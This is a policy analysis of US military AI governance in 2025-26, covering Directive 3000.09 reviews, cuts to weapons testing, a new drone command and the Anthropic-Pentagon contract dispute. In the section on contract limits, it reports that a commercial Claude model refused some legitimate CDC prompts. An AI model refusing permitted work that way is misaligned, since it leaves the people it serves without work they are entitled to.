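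Trump was willing to add paperwork where it suited his aims. Under the memorandum, agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum fairly favourably in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that it requires speed and safeguards together. He also points out that Biden's policy relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary testing of the most advanced models, while Trump's brings testing in-house. In-house testers may understand military missions better, but they answer to leaders who want the models quickly, so the change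 probably makes testing somewhat less independent.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy but has doubts about the people carrying it out. He argues that holding humans accountable works only if those in charge respect institutional checks, and that this White House has acted as if executive power had no limits. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC more harshly accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen proposes that Congress write the limits into law and fund independent evaluation.

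### The case for speed

Officials justify the hurry mainly by pointing to what other countries are doing. In Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, says that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States must catch up. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz, one of Trump's main aims for AI is to keep a technological lead over China. His memorandum adds that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, an American delay could leave less careful countries with better weapons than the United States has.

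Officials also blame the Pentagon itself. Hegseth argues that a risk-averse culture has slowed innovation and kept the best equipment from the troops, Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI* reports. At a SpaceX factory in Texas, he promised to stop "running a peacetime science fair" while adversaries ran an arms race, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*.

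Hegseth said in September that the lesson of the war in Ukraine was the need for a system that could keep adapting, with soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs learning from each other, rather than for any one type of drone. This is a good argument for short contracts and frequent software updates. It is a weaker one for less testing, because engineers can adapt a drone only if someone tells them how it failed. For example, a tester who reports within a week that a drone loses its target in smoke helps engineers adapt it.

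Parnell's figure has a similar limitation. It points to a gap in production but doesn't show that weapons reviews caused it. Slow contracts, scarce factories and long tests can all delay a drone, and fixing one may not help with the others. A programme that saved three months on its contract could add a month of testing and still finish early.

The argument for speed is strongest for defence. Unknown drones have been flying over American bases, and a commander who waits months for permission to buy jammers leaves people exposed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the task force that coordinates the work.

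That rule makes the harm from waiting visible, which a fair assessment needs. But if officials don't also keep a record of approvals that went wrong, such as one for a jammer that interfered with a passing aircraft, they will learn to fear only delay. In Feaver's terms, the secretary has raised the chance of detection and the likely penalty for delay but not for haste, which gives an official with honest doubts a reason to approve anyway.

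### One manager for most drones

Hegseth reorganised how the Pentagon buys drones on 29 June. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts one official in charge of small and medium-sized aerial drones, most unmanned boats and submarines, ground robots, defences against drones, and the software for autonomy and swarming. The arrangement excludes the Pentagon's largest acquisition programmes and gives the manager no authority over how commanders use the drones in operations.

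The manager reports to the deputy secretary, and only the deputy and Hegseth have more authority over drone purchases. This bypasses the under secretary for acquisition, who must now "support" the manager. It also takes decisions away from the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who must follow the manager's directions on programmes and spending as far as the law allows. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, calls this the latest step in Hegseth's push to field weapons faster.

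Besides having power over contracts, the manager decides when a programme may move to its next stage and when a drone is ready for mass production. The same person sets the safety standards and oversees operational tests. The manager can also classify information about the programmes, comment on the performance of staff on loan from other offices, and lead the briefings to Congress. Heads of other Pentagon organisations must coordinate with the manager before discussing these drones with Congress.

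Other officials still have some authority. The deputy secretary chairs a board that includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the under secretaries for acquisition and research, and the three service secretaries. The general counsel approves and supervises the manager's lawyers. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy, though he must coordinate with the manager. The order does not change senior review.

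Shorter reporting lines can also improve oversight. The manager must brief the deputy secretary in person every quarter, including on test results, so fewer people might soften bad news along the way. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows, without first persuading three services.

Direct reporting does not always make an organisation simpler. In August the Navy created its own direct-reporting manager for robotic systems, according to Seapower's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). Two people who report directly to different bosses may spend a lot of time negotiating with each other.

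The proposed budget makes the manager's judgement more important. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the June order placed under the manager, previously received about $226 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group and nearly $74 billion across all drone and counter-drone programmes, according to Inside Government Contracts. If Congress approves anything close to that and the number of testers and lawyers stays the same, they will have far less time for each system, even if every review stays in place.

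### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's plans for a drone headquarters grew quickly. In April he told a House committee to expect a sub-unified command, which MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* explains is a headquarters within an existing combatant command. A combatant commander can create one with the secretary's approval. (US Southern Command set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command the same month, which is a separate body.)

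The Senate Armed Services Committee then proposed something larger, a four-star command, in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). DefenseScoop reports that the proposal included special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. Some of the pressure for a new command therefore came from Congress, which is also supposed to check how Hegseth runs it.

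On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is to have "service-like authorities". Combatant commands normally fight with forces and equipment the services provide, but Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations". Troops who use drones would have more influence over which ones the Pentagon buys, and could get faults corrected sooner. But a headquarters that has chosen a drone, paid for it and built its plans around it may be reluctant to accept that it doesn't work.

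A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, is a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, on leave from running the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. His deputy, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led the development of unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. By having Strasiser report to him directly, Hegseth probably hears a view he would otherwise miss, since a senior enlisted man rarely gets to tell a defence secretary what works in combat.

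Hegseth's other appointments are harder to judge. He made Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the co-founder of Anduril, co-directors of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey have technical knowledge that few officials can match, but their companies stand to gain if the study concludes that the military needs more of what they make or should buy it faster.

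According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser wrote in an open letter in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they will judge success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution that the military can produce at scale. This measure includes some check on quality, since a solution that fails in combat would not count, but it doesn't obviously include harm to bystanders.

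Their one-page memo of 30 November set the timetable described earlier, which runs to 1 October 2027. The team's guidance to the forces and its directions to the services on robotics career fields were due on 4 December, almost four weeks before the deadline for talking to Congress about what the command may do.

Vincent reports that, under the memo, Hegseth would delegate "available authorities" if Congress doesn't authorise the command. A secretary can delegate only powers he already has, but Hegseth can do a lot with those. In the June order, he created the drone manager under existing law, with control over budgets, standards and production. He could probably build much of the new command in the same way and leave Congress to decide whether to recognise it.

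Congress would still control the money. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. Senators can also refuse to confirm the commander. Both powers give Hegseth a reason to answer their questions, though neither lets them examine a particular drone.

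### Lost time and lost objections

In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University article, Annett and Giordano argue that the January initiative changes who has the authority to decide. The June order supports their argument. This change may also remove useful objections, depending on who lost authority and what they knew.

Bypassing the under secretary for acquisition probably makes oversight only slightly less independent. He already answered to Hegseth, and he keeps his seat on the board and his part in senior review. If he was mostly approving what others had examined, the change saves time with little loss of scrutiny. The services' loss of authority is more serious, because they have their own operators and test results and may know things about a drone that the manager's office does not.

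Suppose an Army tester finds that a swarm sometimes mistakes ambulances for supply lorries. Before the June order, the tester could have tried to persuade the Army's leaders to hold back production. Now the decision belongs to the manager, who also oversees the test and may have promised the deputy secretary a delivery date. The Army secretary can still raise the problem at the board, but only after hearing about it, and a tester on loan to the manager's office may hesitate to report it because the manager can comment on his performance.

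The main problem in that example is that the manager under pressure to deliver quickly also controls much of the evidence that could justify a delay. The short reporting line matters less. Hegseth could keep the direct line to the deputy secretary, the faster contracts and the single budget, but give the safety standards and the oversight of tests to someone who answers to a different superior. This would not add a step to the buying process, and the tester could report the ambulances to someone who had not promised a delivery date.

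## Review and testing before a weapon is fielded

Directive 3000.09 still generally requires senior officials outside the new drone manager's office to review a drone that chooses its own targets. How well this review protects people depends on which weapons the directive covers and who gathers the evidence for each approval.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator steers to the target. Every weapon it covers must go through realistic testing and a legal review. Autonomous weapons need senior review as well, but the directive exempts some of them, along with all purely semi-autonomous weapons. The exemptions are:

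- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets, not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link

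The 2023 version widened these exemptions. It added one for defending unmanned vehicles, and it no longer requires a defensive weapon to be at the base it protects. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could be read very broadly. A robot dog carrying supplies might come near enemy tanks, which count as objects even with people inside, and fire on them with an automatic cannon. Its makers would not have needed senior approval.

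Defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people. Patriot air-defence batteries, which have an automatic mode for massed attacks, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. Ordinary testing matters more for exempt defensive weapons because no senior official has to check the results.

The military service that wants a weapon initially decides whether to submit it for review. It can seek advice from a working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices, and Pentagon buying rules are supposed to require it to record any decision that a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has asked for more clarity about who is responsible for that decision. A service facing a delivery date can save time by classing its own weapon as semi-autonomous.

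### What the reviewers must see, and how to skip the review

The same weapon needs approval twice, and the reviewers must verify different things each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the vice chairman |
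| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Control of an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in data, surroundings and use |
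| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

At the first review, the officials must also verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. At both reviews, they check that any AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

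The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended but sets no pass mark. Human Rights Watch points out that the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure". The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until those exist for a given type of weapon, three officials can reasonably disagree about whether the same error rate is acceptable.

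For major programmes, formal development begins at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, after engineers have reduced the main technical risks. Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the directive, said in 2023 that it does not cover earlier laboratory work and field experiments. A company can therefore build and fly an autonomous prototype before anyone reviews it. But any operational use, even of a prototype, counts as fielding under the directive, so a commander cannot use an experimental weapon in war without the second approval.

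Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the requirement for senior approvals and for the checks listed in the table. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but no senior official has to confirm that they were met.

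Since June, the deputy secretary, who can waive the review, has also been the drone manager's direct superior. The deputy secretary therefore oversees the deliveries that a review might delay. The manager cannot request a waiver, so at least one other senior official has to agree that the need is urgent.

### A loitering munition goes through the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. This one has a camera and software that recognises a particular model of air-defence vehicle.

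The first step in the chart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If a soldier will always pick the vehicle on a screen before the munition attacks, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. That remains true if the radio link fails after the soldier chooses and the munition finishes the attack alone.

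But the Army expects heavy jamming, so it wants a second mode. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the munition will attack any vehicle of that model within a ten-kilometre square. Under the directive, a model of vehicle is too general to count as a specific target group, and one autonomous mode makes the whole weapon autonomous, so the Army has to go on to the next question.

The munition qualifies for none of the exemptions, so it needs senior review. It does not defend a crewed platform, a base or unmanned vehicles, and its explosives disqualify it as a non-lethal weapon. If the Army instead mounted the same munition on an unmanned supply truck to shoot down approaching drones under a soldier's supervision, it would be exempt.

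At the first review, the three officials might ask what happens when the air-defence vehicle is parked beside a clinic, or when the munition runs low on power before finding a target. If they approve the design, the Army develops and tests the munition. If the trials show that it sometimes mistakes a civilian crane lorry for the air-defence vehicle, the officials could refuse to field it at the second review, or wait for engineers to correct the software. If they refuse, the chart ends with an instruction not to field the system.

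A year later, an update adds artillery to the list of targets. The directive requires a new review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Adding artillery probably qualifies. An update that improves recognition of the original vehicle is harder to classify. The Pentagon wants frequent updates, and each time somebody has to decide whether the change is substantial. Deciding that it isn't is quicker because it avoids a new review.

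The Army could also avoid the review by leaving the software in the munition and ordering soldiers never to use the second mode. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would take it outside the exemption. Only that rule would then prevent a unit under heavy jamming from switching the mode on.

### Little public evidence of use

In March 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed senior review under the directive, which was then more than six years old. Breaking Defense later suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The services may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions.

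Since then the Pentagon has become less open. In 2023 its spokespeople repeatedly refused to discuss whether any particular weapon had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That August, an unnamed senior official said "we have started that process" but added that the details were classified. So at least one review had probably begun by then, but the official did not say whether it had led to an approval.

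In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. Just Security later noted that there were no reports of American forces deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied deploying one.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If that is literally true, very few weapons would need senior review. The statement may describe current practice, but the directive does not require a human in the loop, and it expressly allows supervised weapons that fire unless an operator stops them.

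Congress should know more than the public. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 added legal reviews to that report and created a separate duty to report waivers. Within 30 days of each waiver, the secretary must send the committees the reasons for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a copy of the provision in a database of AI laws. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The duty also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

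Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the provision does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the date it first gave. An open-ended waiver could last for years after a single notice and might not appear in later annual reports. They suggest requiring regular updates.

The duty also covers only waivers, so a service that decides its munition is semi-autonomous does not have to give notice, even if the decision is wrong. It is also unclear whether the duty would apply if the Barrier Removal Board set aside the directive itself. Officials could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive, which the law's wording allows but which would defeat its purpose.

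### The rewrite and the argument over definitions

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. No new version appeared to be public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the directive without announcing it. If it did change the directive, some members of Congress should already know, because the law requires the secretary to report a change to the defence committees within 30 days. The 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules.

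Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that hurried changes could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond to such an incident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might then have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Even officials who mainly want to win therefore have a military reason to support careful review.

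Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The Republican senator Mike Rounds said any policy on AI might be out of date within six months. His point is a better argument for the yearly review than for a 90-day rewrite, since regular corrections make it less important to finish everything at once. A House bill would allow a year for the rewrite.

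Proposals also differ on what the new version should cover. Just Security recommends keeping the existing categories but clarifying how narrow a "specific target group" must be. The directive gives only a few examples, which leave many possible readings between one formation of tanks and "any armoured vehicle". Just Security also calls on the Pentagon to explain how the categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

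CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes classifying as an autonomous weapon any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or on a server. It argues that the directive defines autonomy by what a system does, but that officials still think of a weapon as the drone or missile that explodes. If a command program picks the targets and sends drones to hit them, the important decision happens in the program.

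This would close a gap that could otherwise let a military put all the target selection in a central program and connect it to simple drones, none of which would be autonomous on its own. But the proposed definition would probably not cover the Maven Smart System as long as a person approves each target, because that approval would count as intervention. The software that ranks targets for a hurried analyst would remain outside senior review. Extending the review to all such software would be difficult, since three of the Pentagon's busiest officials would have to examine programs that change every few weeks.

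Even specialists use the word "autonomous" inconsistently. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself, as an autonomous weapon already in use. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, but later refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Officials responsible for delivering a weapon can easily exploit this uncertainty.

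Human Rights Watch has criticized a change in how the directive defines "unintended engagement", its term for the accidents it is meant to prevent. The 2012 definition covered force that harmed people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2023 definition covers force "against" them, which Human Rights Watch fears could exclude indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians need. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term.

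### Legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops it. The article does not specify who should carry out the review, and states do not have to publish the results.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36. It has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974, under Pentagon rules that are older than the protocol. Pentagon lawyers mainly ask whether a weapon would cause needless suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a particular target, and whether any specific rule bans it. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires them to consider both domestic and international law,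 and to review modifications as well as new purchases.

The practical difference may be small for a missile but larger for targeting software, which is arguably a means or method of warfare under Article 36, although the directive does not treat it as a weapon. The American procedure is also easier to change, because a future secretary could rewrite the Pentagon's rules on legal review. The law of war would still apply to every attack.

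A legal review covers the expected use of a weapon, not each strike. Lawyers might approve the imagined loitering munition for open desert and advise against using it near a town. To do that, they need to know how often it confuses a crane lorry with an air-defence vehicle, and under what conditions. They cannot work this out from the design, so a legal opinion on a weapon that chooses its own targets is only as reliable as the weapon's test results.

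### What independent testing adds

A developer's tests mainly show whether a weapon meets its specification. They help find faults early, but the people running them often know the system well and choose conditions in which it should work. Operational testers give the weapon to ordinary troops and try to recreate wartime conditions. For the loitering munition, they might hide vehicles under nets, build decoys, jam the radio and drive civilian lorries through the area. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour once they learn how the weapon works.

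American start-ups sent autonomous drones to Ukraine that were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam with fairly basic equipment, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A realistic trial might have revealed these problems before soldiers found them in combat.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. A letter from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), describes the office as independent by law, with the director reporting to both the secretary and Congress. Congress therefore gets an assessment of the largest programmes, and of others on an oversight list, from someone who is not trying to sell or deliver the weapon.

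Under Directive 3000.09, the office also oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, sets rules for collecting data on the weapons after they enter service, and helps decide when a software change requires more testing. It is represented on the working group that supports senior review. The three officials who approve a weapon therefore depend on this office for much of their independent evidence.

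### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian staff and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review, which found that the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and that this made it harder to get the best systems to the troops quickly. Hegseth put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support within seven days and appointed the Navy's deputy for testing to run it. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

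The cuts are partly reasonable, because the services already have their own testers and a second office that repeats their work takes time and money. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much of the work was redundant, and the lawmakers complained in August 2026 that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

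The best evidence of the effects comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. Remaining staff said they had taken on more programmes, some in areas they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that managed it had to stop work, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified programmes.

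According to the GAO, authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. (The lawmakers' letter gives a starting figure of 126.) The partial recovery suggests that 30 was too few. Over the same period, the number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The average workload therefore rose from about three programmes per post before the cuts to nearly four in January, a smaller increase than the staff cuts alone would suggest. The loss of specialists may matter more, as the land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5.

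The Army's new rifle was among the programmes removed from DOT&E's oversight list, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. Some removals may have been justified, and GAO found that several factors had contributed to them. Removing a rifle was still an odd choice, because the office was created partly in response to problems with the M16.

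GAO relied heavily on interviews with the office's own staff, who have an interest in its budget. It did not identify a weapon that failed in combat because of the cuts, but finding one after only a year would have been surprising. The staff mainly worried that weapons would reach the troops with undocumented faults, which tend to be discovered only when someone uses the weapon.

Drones and AI systems are especially likely to escape the test office's attention. Many new projects use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid purchases. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the lawmakers' letter. Staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid some tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons whichever route a programme takes, but it does not require the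 director to approve every weapon's test plan.

The public can also see less of the results. The lawmakers wrote that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Congress can still get information in other ways, but journalists and outside engineers had used those reports to learn which weapons had problems.

The Pentagon may be seeking to cut the office's budget again, by about two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, though that figure is unconfirmed. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Capaccio reported in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that lawmakers also praised the office for helping to prevent the "catastrophic failure" of weapons, in a legally non-binding statement accompanying an $839 billion defence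 spending measure.

Another way to deal with slow testing is to involve testers early. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which together account for most of its weapons spending, largely left out leading practices such as this. If a tester joins the loitering-munition project in its first months, engineers can correct the crane-lorry problem before building hundreds of munitions. But early involvement takes more of the testers' time, and a smaller office has less time available.

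### Do clear rules speed weapons up?

Some supporters and critics of the 2023 directive agree that it made autonomous weapons easier to field. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version required a review but did not explain how to get one. The new version added the flow chart and the working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought this gave programme managers a "green light", because they now knew which criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against such weapons, said the directive was not "a policy of self-restraint".

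This is plausible, since a manager who does not know whom to ask may drop a project or keep a human in the loop to avoid trouble. The absence of any required review before 2019 fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the technology not being ready. Horowitz also described the 2023 changes as relatively minor, so they may not have sped things up much. The wider exemptions do save time, but by removing some weapons from the review altogether.

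Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the review restrains weapons, because it can influence weapons that never go through it. For example, Anduril's Altius drones can do more by themselves than operators reportedly let them do. The company may have left the decision to the operator because of the directive, because the software was not reliable enough, or because customers wanted it that way. If the directive was the reason, it restrained a weapon even though no one refused an application.

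Clear rules can also save time and make a weapon safer. The makers of the loitering munition know from the start that they will have to show how it performs against decoys and camouflage, so they can plan those trials early instead of discovering the requirement a month before delivery. The rules then mainly delay weapons whose developers cannot produce the evidence, and a review ought to delay those weapons.

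Senior review works only if the test evidence is sound. The three approving officials will not repeat the trials, and the directive lets them decide what counts as sufficient confidence. If few independent specialists have examined the tests, a programme can complete every step with weak results. The cuts to the test office therefore probably threaten senior review more than any lack of clarity in its procedure.

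The Pentagon could resolve much of this dispute without naming any weapons by publishing how many it has reviewed, how many it refused or sent back for changes, and how long the reviews took.

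## Limits written into contracts by AI companies

The companies that build AI models can also restrict how the military uses them. A company can include a usage policy in the contract, which lists things customers agree not to do. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks them. It can refuse to sell, or threaten to withdraw what it has already sold.

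A contract clause does not slow down combat operations, but it stops a prohibited use only if someone notices the breach and the company is willing to sue or withdraw. A classifier or a cautious model can block a request immediately, though it may block legitimate requests too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

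Government lawyers later cited that incident in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the best-documented case of a supplier trying to limit military AI. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August.

### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

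Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. As an example, he said publicly that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

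In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy made an "any lawful use" clause mandatory in the department's AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use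 the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

Amodei publicly refused in a statement on 26 February. In it, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

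At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though the government's lawyers later conceded he had no legal authority to do so.

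Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close here".

### A four-page memo and two lawsuits

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the result. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But evidence in court showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

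Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about access if officials had shown the company their reasons and let it reply.

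This is fairly good evidence that skipping checks can lead to bad decisions. Officials decided in a few days, relied on one person with a stake in the outcome, and got a central fact wrong. But Lin also concluded that the security concern was a pretext for punishing a critic. If she is right, a longer process might have improved the memo without changing the decision.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws.

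| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the government's measures | 8 April: the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, and Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |
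| Latest position | Lin set the designation aside | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

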